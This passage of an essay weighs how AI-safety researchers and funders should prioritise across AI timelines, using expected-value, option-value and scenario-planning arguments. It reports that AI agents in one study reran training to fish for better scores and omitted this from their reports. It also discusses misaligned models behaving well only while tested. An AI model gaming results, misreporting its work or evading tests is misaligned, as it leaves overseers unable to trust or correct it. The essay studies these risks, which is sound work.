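The risk of power concentration in the table differs by only a few percentage points between dates, but its causes change a great deal. Forethought defines extreme concentration as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's estimate starts from the chance that China or the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. She puts the chance of extreme concentration at about 50% if China gains this lead, and uses the table's coup risk if the United States does.

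| Taylor's figures | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The United States gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of a coup if the United States dominates | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Contribution of the Chinese cases (recomputed) | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Contribution of the American cases (recomputed) | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Total risk of extreme concentration (recomputed) | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

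The total for 2045 is slightly above the 25% that she uses in her main calculation. The date affects the source of the risk more than the total. Nearly four fifths of the risk in the 2027 scenario comes from a coup in the United States, while about nine tenths in the 2045 scenario comes from Chinese dominance. Preventing extreme power concentration would therefore require protecting American institutions in the 2027 scenario, and influencing the balance between the two countries, or politics inside China, in the 2045 scenario.

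MacAskill reaches similar totals in a different way. He gives a 90% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage in the 2027 scenario, 75% in 2035 and 60% in 2045. He puts the chance that the United States, rather than China, wins the race at 95%, 80% and 50% in those scenarios. He estimates the risk of extreme concentration at 50% if China wins and 10 to 20% if the United States does, depending on the year. Both authors rely on the same guess about China, which neither derives from data, so their similar totals are only weak evidence that either is right.

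### Researchers and funders

If the future is worth 31 to 56% more in the 2035 scenario, work on takeover risk has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if it can remove at least that much more risk there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could plausibly do this. The 2027 scenario leaves little time to train new people, so talent is scarcer than money, and those already working on the problem are unusually valuable. Many of them also work at or with the leading AI companies, so the companies are more likely to use what they develop.

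Funders, by contrast, may have no good way to spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because new organisations take time to build. By 2035, they could have scaled up their spending gradually, and might be able to hire AI workers to do safety research. Unlike human employees, AI workers would be available in any number at the same level of skill. Forethought therefore advises funders working on takeover risk to focus on timelines nearer 2035.

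*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* also predicts that the resources available for safety will keep growing. The effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has grown by about 10 to 25% a year. The copy of the note on the community's forum gives some of the evidence, including that committed money grew by 24% a year between 2015 and 2021, excluding money from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. From 2027 to 2035, these rates would multiply resources by between two and six. But if the rest of the safety field grows just as fast, the community's share of the work stays the same. Under logarithmic returns, its effect would then be about the same at either date, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model.

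For people trying to improve the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on longer timelines, such as 2045. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover with more time to prepare, and Forethought doesn't know whether such projects could achieve more or less at later dates. However, today's AI may be unusually safe because developers first train it on human writing, and a later approach might lack that advantage.

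A higher chance of avoiding takeover can justify only a limited preference for later dates. If that chance is 70% in the 2027 scenario, even complete safety in 2045 would make a given improvement to the future only 43% more valuable. Someone who could make a 50% larger improvement in 2027 than in 2045, perhaps because they already advise a leading company, should still prefer the early date. The limit is much looser for a pessimist who puts the 2027 chance at 20%, because the same improvement could then be worth up to five times as much in 2045.

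### The case for short timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that people should plan for a wide range of AI timelines instead of a single best guess. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at roughly 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also expected more leverage on short timelines because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, work is easier to design for a world that has changed less, and people think more practically about the near future.

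Another of his reasons was that short timelines are riskier, and most interventions do more good in riskier worlds. He noted that this depended on his views about the level of risk. The hidden-difficulty model shows why, because in it movability peaks at even odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding takeover in the 2027 scenario and an 80% chance in the 2035 scenario. If a unit of effort shifts the log-odds equally in both, it removes 1.5 times as much risk in 2027. That is enough to prefer 2027 on Taylor's figures, which require a factor of 1.31, but not on MacAskill's, which require 1.56. If the chance in 2027 is only 15%, the same effort removes less risk in 2027 than in 2035, and 2035 is better on both sets of figures.

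The same reasoning can lead optimists to plan for early AI and pessimists to plan for late AI. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney points out that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may come from unusually early AI, so people trying to prevent catastrophe should prepare for that. If catastrophe is very likely, the worlds that avoid it may mostly be ones where AI came late, and people who focus on scenarios where they can still succeed would invest in those. He thinks the arguments for shorter timelines are somewhat stronger overall, and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

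Greenblatt's argument about transfer depends less on the level of risk. He expects work designed for short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and work designed for long timelines to be less useful if AI comes sooner. In an invented example, a project designed for early AI does 10 points of good if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late, while a project designed for late AI does 10 if AI comes late and 1 if it comes early. The two projects do equal expected good if early AI has a 40% chance. Above 40%, the first project is better, even if late AI is more likely.

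Forethought accepts that short-timeline research also builds a community that can work on other problems later. But it warns that some long-timeline work would lose time it needs if people waited to see whether AI comes early. For example, a candidate for a junior political office needs years to reach a more influential one, and a strong safety community in China would probably take a long time to develop.

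Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that a large share of the work should perhaps aim at improving the future beyond survival, and that this work may have more leverage on longer timelines. He disagreed with both claims but was very uncertain. If he changed his mind about them, his conclusion would move much closer to Forethought's, even if his forecast of when AI will arrive stayed the same.

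### Levin's multipliers

In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin, a grantmaker for US AI policy work at Coefficient Giving, proposed measuring timelines by when people will make the most important decisions about AI. He considers the arrival of a very capable system a poor deadline because people will still be making those decisions afterward. He reports that Greenblatt endorsed putting 15% of "decision importance" before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036.

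Levin then multiplied each share by an estimate of leverage. He used 3 for the period before 2029, 1 for the two middle periods and ⅓ for the period after 2036, and scaled the results to add up to 100%. The middle row below shows milder multipliers for comparison.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance alone | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Multipliers of 1.5 and ⅔ | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
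| Levin's multipliers of 3 and ⅓ | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

With Levin's multipliers, the period before 2029 goes from the least important to the most important. With the milder ones, the period after 2036 remains the most important by a small margin. Levin says his numbers are "quite possibly" totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and thought there were comparably good arguments for higher and lower numbers. He also took the timing and the main arguments about leverage from Greenblatt, so his calculation is better read as a development of Greenblatt's view than as separate evidence for it.

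Levin's example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would then make this person 40% more effective until the end of 2036. By decision importance alone, starting work immediately is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points, and taking the degree is slightly better at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 points. With the threefold multiplier, starting immediately is worth 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 points, while the degree is still worth 63.

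A multiplier much smaller than three would reverse the decision. The degree adds 18 points in the later years but gives up 15 points before 2029, so it is the worse choice if the earlier points are multiplied by more than 1.2. On the other hand, a degree that made someone 40% more effective would be worth taking at a multiplier of 1.1. Nobody can estimate leverage that precisely, so the choice should depend more on things the student can find out, such as whether a good policy job is available now.

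### What would justify dropping a date?

All these calculations leave out or simplify timeline forecasts, which can change within months. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 60% chance of an "Automated Coder" by January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would value more than its human software engineers. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Halstead, expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They had changed their minds after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

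A change of this size can easily outweigh the differences in Forethought's table. If work could remove equal amounts of takeover risk in the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, the 2027 scenario would need to be only 1.31 times as likely on Taylor's figures, or 1.56 times on MacAskill's, to deserve more weight. But the leverage of work on the 2027 scenario has probably changed too. Forethought published the note in January 2026, 23 months before the end of 2027. By early December, fewer than 13 months remained, so a project that needs a year and a half can no longer help in that scenario, however likely it has become.

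None of the published estimates comes close to justifying a field that prepares for only one date. In Levin's calculation, the period after 2036 has 13% of the total even though he gives it a ninth of the leverage of the period before 2029. To cut that share to 1%, he would need a multiplier of about 1/44 instead of ⅓. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, direct work on the early case would be worth a hundredth of work on the late case only if early AI were about 1,500 times less likely, with the other medians unchanged. The researchers he asked thought it was at most about six times less likely.

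A project can still have no value on some timelines. Recruiting school students will hardly help if AI research is fully automated next year, and a detailed plan built around today's AI companies may be useless in 2045. Delaney therefore recommends that people at leading AI developers and in important government jobs concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups agree about how likely each timeline is.

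## When is it better to investigate or wait than to act?

Someone who doubts that anyone can influence a scenario has two options besides working on it or dropping it. She can spend part of her time finding out how tractable it is, or put off the decision until she knows more. Both options are reasons not to set hard scenarios aside too soon. They also depend on each other, because what she learns is useful only if she still has a choice to make, and waiting doesn't help unless she learns something in the meantime.

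### What a test is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Consider a researcher planning her next year. Familiar work would do 100 points of good. She could instead work on a doubtful scenario that has a 10% chance of being tractable. If it is, her year does 500 points of good, and if it isn't, the year is wasted. Gambling on it blindly is worth

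0.1 × 500 = 50

or half as much as the familiar work. With no further information, she should leave the scenario alone.

A free and perfect test would let her switch only when the scenario really was tractable:

(0.1 × 500) + (0.9 × 100) = 140

The test is worth 40 points, although nine times out of ten it only confirms what she would have done anyway.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 90% of the time, whether or not the scenario is tractable, there are four possible outcomes.

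| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario is tractable | 9% | 1% |
| Scenario is intractable | 9% | 81% |

Half of the positive results are false alarms. But an even chance of 500 points is worth 250, so she should still switch after a positive result. The whole plan is worth

(0.09 × 500) + (0.82 × 100) = 127

and the imperfect test adds 27 points.

Testing also takes time. If the good she does is proportional to the time she has left, it is worth spending up to 15 weeks of the year on the perfect test, or 11 weeks on the one that is right 90% of the time.

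Other people can use the result too. If the test took her whole year, she would give up 100 points of familiar work. The result is worth 27 points for each year of work it guides, so the total gain would exceed that loss once four researchers had each used it to plan a year (assuming that their returns didn't fall as more of them switched). Such tests therefore benefit the field as a whole more than any one researcher, and researchers will probably run too few of them unless somebody funds them. This matters most in areas where hardly anyone has tried anything, which Hadshar found to be the case for AI-driven power concentration.

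### When learning changes nothing

A test is worthless if no result would change the plan. The researcher should switch to the scenario only if it has more than a 20% chance of being tractable, since at 20% switching has an expected value of 100 points, the same as her familiar work. A test that is right less than about 69% of the time can't raise her estimate of that chance from 10% to 20%, so she shouldn't spend even a day on it.

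Nor should she repeat the better test after a negative result. A positive result the second time would cancel out the first and return her to 10%, where she would still choose the familiar work. After a positive result, a second test could be useful, because a negative result would then change her mind. (This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently.)

The value of a test also depends on how sure she was to begin with.

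| Chance that the scenario is tractable | Best plan without a test | With a perfect test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 104 | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 20% | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 90% | 450 | 460 | 10 |

The gain from investigating is greatest at 20%, where the two options are equally good. Someone who gives the scenario a 1% chance of being tractable has little reason to investigate, unless the possible benefit is much larger. If a year's work on a tractable scenario did 5,000 points of good, a perfect test would be worth 49 points even at 1%. So people have the most reason to study a scenario if they think working on it might be enormously valuable, or if they aren't very sure that it is hopeless.

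Information can also come too late. A three-year study of how to influence a treaty has no value for that treaty if governments will sign it in two years. If there is a 30% chance that the opportunity to act will end before the result arrives, the 27 points fall to about 19. On the shortest AI timelines, even an accurate study may be useless if it is slow.

### A bad approach or a hard problem?

Often the only way to test whether a problem is tractable is to try an approach. If it doesn't work, the approach may have been bad or the problem may be hard. The economist Nicholas Wu models this ambiguity in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). In his model, a solver wants one breakthrough as soon as possible. She can spend resources to think up a new approach, which is either valid or flawed. Only a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a random time that tends to come sooner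 if the problem is easy. She can't see which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is.

If she knew the difficulty, her best plan would be to put a fixed amount of effort into each approach, drop it if it hadn't succeeded, and never return to it. Wu proves that when she doesn't know the difficulty, she should go back to approaches she has abandoned and spend longer on her existing approaches before each new one.

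In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and there is a 50% chance that the problem is hard, in which case valid approaches succeed at half the rate. The solver works on her first approach for 1.06 units of time and then on a second for just as long. If neither has succeeded, she divides her effort between them until time 2.25, when she starts a third. Applying Bayes' rule to these numbers explains this schedule.

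| | At the start | After the first approach fails | After the second also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Chance that the first approach is valid | 75% | 41% | 43% |

The first approach looks slightly better after the second one fails, because it is now more likely that both failed because the problem is hard. It isn't expected to succeed any faster than before, since even a valid approach to a hard problem is slow. But the second failure lowers the expected success rate of a new approach by nearly 7%, and that of the first approach by less than 1%. A new approach also takes effort to think up, so the old ones are the better choice for a while.

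Whether she should ever stop looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. If hard problems just take longer to solve, Wu finds that she should never stop, even if she wouldn't have started on a problem she knew to be hard. After a lot of failed effort, the most likely explanation is that all her approaches were flawed, and effort on a flawed approach gives no information about how hard the problem is. In the example, if she kept working on only the first two approaches until each had received five units of effort, the chance that the problem is hard would fall back from 69% to 51%. If hard problems are impossible to solve, she should stop thinking up new approaches after a certain number of failures.

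AI safety researchers may still have good reason to give up on a problem. Wu's solver has nothing else to do, but a researcher may have familiar work worth 100 points to do instead. Wu also assumes that trying doesn't change the problem, but notes that a bad policy can make later policies less effective. A botched campaign for AI regulation could do the same. The result is better taken as a warning against concluding too much from one failure. Before concluding that a scenario is intractable, a researcher should ask how many different approaches people have tried and whether they stayed with any of them long enough.

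They may have tried too few approaches. In another part of the paper, an investor pays an entrepreneur a share of the value of success but can't observe how she divides her effort. The entrepreneur does all the work of thinking up new approaches and receives only part of the benefit, so she tries fewer of them than would be best for both and spends too long on each. Grant-funded researchers are in a similar position, so when one tells a funder that a problem is hopeless, that researcher may have tried only a few approaches.

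AI systems can also give up too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to carry out research projects. When one agent's early attempts to build a detector failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper reporting a negative result. It could have handed the problem to fresh copies that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but agents rarely did this. The experiment may have encouraged the mistake, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain.

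### Keeping a choice open

Sometimes a planner can learn more by waiting, if she hasn't already done something she can't undo. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until she knows more. For example, a planner who preserves a valley this year can still dam it next year, but she can't restore it after damming it. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) applied this idea to building on wild land, and Claude Henry published a related analysis of irreversible investments the same year.

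Suppose a dam is worth 20 points if a planner builds it now and 18 if she builds it next year. The untouched valley has a 30% chance of being worth 50 points, perhaps because it shelters a rare species, and is otherwise worth nothing. A survey will determine the valley's value within a year.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 20 |
| Never build | 0.3 × 50 = 15 |
| Wait for the survey, then choose | (0.3 × 50) + (0.7 × 18) = 27.6 |

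A planner who compares only building now with never building will build now, which is worth 7.6 points less in expectation than waiting. Waiting is better because of the survey. Without it, she would know no more next year than she does now, and her best option after waiting would be to build for 18 points.

The survey therefore adds 9.6 points for someone who has already decided to wait, but only 7.6 for someone who could still build at once. Economists have called both gains "option value", and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows how they are related. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that Arrow and Fisher's option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision, although one limits the other. It also shows that some of these results change when the planner can choose how much to develop.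 This matters for AI safety because the field can put five people on a scenario instead of none or five hundred.

Irreversibility can favour either waiting or acting, depending on what can't be undone. An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as well as the damage it prevents. Fishing boats, for instance, may be useless for anything else, so their owners can't recover their money if the fish run out. Similarly, a funder who builds a large institute for a scenario that never happens may be left with specialists whose skills don't transfer. But if she waits, the people she needs may take other jobs, or legislators may settle the question first.

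### When waiting is a mistake

Consider preparation that costs 10 points now and pays 100 if a scenario occurs, which has a 20% chance. Preparing now is worth

(0.2 × 100) − 10 = 10

If she waits until she knows whether the scenario will occur, she pays only when she needs to. If late preparation costs L, waiting is worth

0.2 × (100 − L)

| Cost of late preparation | Value of waiting | Value of preparing now |
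|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 10 |
| 30 | 14 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 4 | 10 |
| Too late at any price | 0 | 10 |

Waiting is better unless preparing late would take more than 50 points, five times as many as preparing now. The threshold is five times as high because the scenario has a 20% chance of happening, so someone who waits needs to prepare in only one case out of five. If the chance were 50%, waiting would be worse if preparing late took more than twice as many points as preparing now.

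The calculation assumes that she gets a warning in time. If she might not, and late preparation still costs 10, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 56%. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that people who wait until they are certain that AI will rapidly speed up technological progress will have left it too late to prepare. They compare this to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

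A small payment can also keep late preparation possible. If spending 2 points now guarantees that the planner can prepare for 10 points whenever the need becomes clear, the plan is worth

(0.2 × 90) − 2 = 16

which is better than preparing fully now, and also better than doing nothing if late preparation would otherwise cost more than 20. In practice, this might mean paying a few people to stay expert in a scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest something similar for advanced nanotechnology. They see little value in preparing for it now, because it will probably arrive late, but would still like some people to understand it.

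### Leaving hard problems to future AI

The boldest case for waiting is that future AI systems will solve the hard problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and reject a version of this argument in which alignment is the only problem worth working on now. On that view, a badly misaligned superintelligent AI will take over and no other problem will matter, whereas people can use an aligned one to solve the remaining problems.

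They accept that waiting often makes sense. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, for example, extra money spent on searching by hand today will matter only until the AI arrives.

AI's record on hard problems improved greatly in 2026. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. In November, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimization. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, appeared the same month. Mathematicians had tried to solve these problems for decades, so years of failed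 attempts are now weaker evidence that a problem will stay unsolved.

AI research is speeding up as well. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

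The prospect of AI help could make human work today much less valuable. Suppose people will do 100 person-years of work on a problem before its deadline, and AI systems will do the equivalent of another 10,000 if they can help in time. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra person-year is proportional to the percentage it adds to the total, which is about 1% without AI help and 0.01% with it. For someone who is 90% sure that help will come in time, the expected addition is about 0.11%. An extra person-year is therefore about a ninth as valuable as it would be with no prospect of AI help, and over nine tenths of that remaining value comes from the 10% chance that help comes too late.

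More powerful AI would hardly change this. Even if AI systems did the equivalent of a million person-years of work, the average would fall only to 0.10%. The argument for leaving a problem to AI depends much more on confidence that useful help will arrive in time than on how powerful the AI will be.

The evidence is less encouraging for research than for mathematics. The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each of two models got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

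Both models also wrote misleading reports. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Newer models did better, but they still didn't match the human method, even though they had probably seen it during training.

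This tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", so a repeat next year could well turn out differently. But AI help with an uncertain scenario is useful only to the extent that people can check it. Nobody can check a plan for preventing a coup line by line, the way a computer can check a formal proof. In the researcher's example, suppose that an AI system investigates the doubtful scenario and always recognises when it is tractable. If the system also reports that the scenario is tractable in more than about 44% of cases where it isn't, its positive reports aren't reliable enough to justify switching, and the investigation is useless to her.

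Knowing when AI is ready to take over may be difficult too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Alignment is particularly hard to delegate to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that either early human-level systems would already have to be aligned, or people would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones. Even then, those systems might not solve the problem quickly. The paper therefore recommends preparing for a long halt in AI development. A halt would also give people more time to use whatever help they could safely get from existing systems.

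### Choices that close before help arrives

Even excellent AI help can come too late for some choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company before superintelligence exists. Asking a more capable system later to restore the balance of power would then be pointless, because whoever had seized power would control it.

Other opportunities close before the problem arrives. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last important one had stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some processes also take years, however good the AI advisers involved are. Voters have to wait years to replace politicians, and countries may need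 years to negotiate a treaty.

The most interesting of these opportunities exists only because nobody yet knows who will win. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a race to superintelligence, and the winner will control everything. Suppose also that each values its share of the world's resources by the square root, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. Without a deal, each expects a value of 0.5. If they agree that the winner will leave the loser a fifth, each expects

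(0.5 × √0.8) + (0.5 × √0.2) ≈ 0.67

Both should want to sign the deal before the race ends. Afterwards, the winner would lose about 0.11 by sharing and gain nothing, so even very good advice would not make the offer attractive. The deal must bind the winner, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very challenging.

Their argument doesn't show that most problems have early deadlines, so a researcher still has to find the deadline for hers. She has good reason to leave the problem alone if no important opportunity will be lost before AI can help. Otherwise, she may be able to work on only the urgent part. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, that countries agree not to send settlers' probes beyond the Solar System for now. That would leave the much harder question of how to divide up other star systems until people had better advice.

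People can also act now so that future AI help arrives sooner or reaches those who need it, for example by collecting the data that a specialised system would need or writing down precise questions for it to answer. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Changing procurement rules and training staff takes time, and the better the models become, the more a government loses by not having done it.

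## Can preparation help when prevention cannot?

The argument for setting aside hard-to-influence scenarios is based on how much people can change a scenario's likelihood, which leaves out what they can do if it happens anyway. Building codes save lives in earthquakes that nobody can stop, and planning for an AI scenario may likewise be worthwhile even if the scenario is almost impossible to prevent.

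### Prevention, shaping and hedging

Prevention makes a scenario less likely to begin. Shaping changes its course while it unfolds, so that it is less likely to reach its worst form. Hedging only reduces the harm it does. Let p be the chance that the scenario begins, q the chance that it then reaches its worst form, and L the loss if it does. If the milder forms do no harm, the expected loss is

p × q × L

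Prevention lowers p, shaping lowers q and hedging lowers L. Suppose p is 20%, q is 50% and L is 100 points. The expected loss is the product of the three, or 10 points, and cutting any one of them by a tenth of its value saves 1 point. A planner who can't change p can still try to change q or L.

Preparing for a likely scenario can also do more good than preventing an unlikely one. Suppose two scenarios would each destroy the same amount of value. The first has a 20% chance of happening and can't be prevented, while the second has a 5% chance that people can reduce. A team could use a year either to save 1% of the value that would be lost in the first scenario or to lower the probability of the second from 5% to 4.9%. Preparing for the first would save twice as much value in expectation.

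| | Calculation | Gain, as a share of the value at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge against the unpreventable scenario | 20% × 1% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Make the preventable scenario less likely | 5% × 1/50 | 0.1 percentage points |

Hedging does twice as much good as prevention here, and it would still be the better choice as long as it reduced the loss by more than 0.5%.

Prevention and hedging partly substitute for each other when they address the same scenario. If prevention halves the probability and hedging halves the loss, together they cut the expected loss by 75% rather than 100%, because hedging helps only in the cases that prevention missed.

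### Assumption-Based Planning

Military planners have long used a similar division. *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty* (Davis, 1989), written at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US military, proposed a core strategy, a strategy for shaping the environment and a hedging strategy. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) set out a full procedure that RAND had developed for the US Army's long-range planning. Planners had usually worked from a single most likely future, but the end of the Cold War made that risky because no single future was very likely any more.

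The procedure starts from an existing plan and has five steps.

1. List the assumptions. These are claims about the future on which the plan rests, and many are unstated. An assumption is important if planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. Planners choose a time horizon and ask what could plausibly happen within it to make each assumption false. They should avoid guessing what *will* happen, and outsiders are often better at this step than insiders.
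3. Set signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. It should be hard to misread and hard to fake.
4. Choose shaping actions, which keep an assumption from failing. (Planners may also want one to fail, if they would prefer the result.) RAND's term covers prevention as well as shaping in the narrower sense used above.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the failure. Planners imagine a world where the assumption has already failed, work out how they would respond, and pick out the parts of the response that they should begin now.

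A later book, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last two steps with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour to lend another car if needed is a hedging action.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used similar methods when considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas in the North Atlantic. The project depended on gas prices staying high, but they could collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved and European countries dropped an informal limit on buying Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore listed politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet reform movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for their rise. Shell also hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and avoiding paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves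 for half what they had cost six months earlier.

One success story is weak evidence for a method. Dewar and colleagues accept that following a single plan can't prove that the method works unless planners can compare it with a rival plan, so they rely instead on whether planners find it useful. Dewar also describes a manufacturer whose plans seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. His team pointed this out in late 2000, but the downturn came before the company had fully considered the possibility. The company was less surprised than it might have been, but still not fully prepared.

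### An AI safety plan that relies on warnings

Anthropic's 2023 plan for pessimistic scenarios was to gather evidence that safety techniques were failing and raise the alarm. The plan relies on a common assumption in AI safety, that clear evidence of danger will appear in time and that people with the power to stop AI development will act on it.

This assumption is important, because without it the plan has little to offer in those scenarios. It is also vulnerable, because the worst scenarios might at first look like the best ones, as Anthropic itself warned. A planner using RAND's method might fill in the remaining steps like this.

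| | If clear evidence doesn't appear in time | If nobody acts on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Models more often recognise that someone is testing them | A developer releases a model despite an unresolved warning from its own testers |
| Shaping action | Pay independent teams to look for failures that standard tests miss | Agree in advance which test results will halt training or release |
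| Hedging action | Restrict what AI systems can access, even if they pass every test | Train staff to run essential services without AI |

The middle column has a problem that Shell did not face, because a misaligned model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts, and a good result could then be misleading. Dewar and colleagues warn that an opponent can falsify some signposts, for example when an enemy army sends false messages. Tests of an AI system carry that risk if the system has reason to mislead its testers. Restricting the system's access is a better hedge, because it doesn't depend on the test being right.

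### Scenario planning for AI risk

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, proposes using scenarios to plan AI governance because forecasts about AI have been unreliable. AI experts disagree widely, and their survey answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the platform Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated the risk of extinction from AI for months and still disagreed.

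The group recommends testing each strategy in several plausible futures. A planner chooses a few uncertain features of the world, such as when advanced AI arrives and how hard alignment is, then combines their possible values. Three arrival dates and three levels of difficulty make nine scenarios, few enough for one person to think through. A study of European competition law with five features had 486 combinations, and another study with 14 features had 15,116,544.

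RAND's planners had faced the same problem. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations, so Dewar and colleagues recommend examining each failure separately unless a particular combination clearly matters. The competition-law study also examined its features one at a time. This saves much work, but whether one feature is good or bad can depend on another. In Convergence Analysis's example, early AI might be worse than late AI in general but better if alignment turns out to be easy.

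The study used an expert survey and a computer to reduce 15 million combinations to four scenarios, so it relied on the expert forecasts that scenario planning was meant to do without. Convergence Analysis accepts that planners still need probabilities, since few strategies work in every scenario and planners must decide which scenarios are more likely. It presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting that can help people find the right questions to forecast.

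The group suggests judging strategies by "threat models", which describe routes to an existential catastrophe, and "theories of victory", which describe routes to avoiding one. Applied strictly, this approach would give no credit to a strategy that only makes a catastrophe less severe. That is reasonable for extinction, since nobody would be left to benefit. But the group also counts permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and some dystopias would be much worse than others.

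### Food after a nuclear winter

People have studied in detail the value of resilient foods, a neglected kind of preparation for global catastrophes. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and crops would fail. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 90% of those who survived the war would die if the sun were blocked for five years, because the world stores only about half a year's food. Storing enough for everyone would be very expensive and slow.

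One proposal is to spend roughly $100 million on planning and research for "resilient foods", which need less sunlight than crops do. Examples include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Efforts to prevent nuclear war receive billions of dollars a year, but this kind of preparation had received less than $1 million. Denkenberger and colleagues divide protection into prevention, response and resilience, and argue that funders should usually spend about equally on all three. This makes sense if the same sum buys a similar proportional reduction in risk at each layer.

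They built two models. One uses Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of researchers, and the other uses the inputs of his co-author Anders Sandberg.

| Average input for a full-scale nuclear war | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years that preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
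| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |
| Rough total gain (the first four rows multiplied together) | 1.5% | 0.5% |

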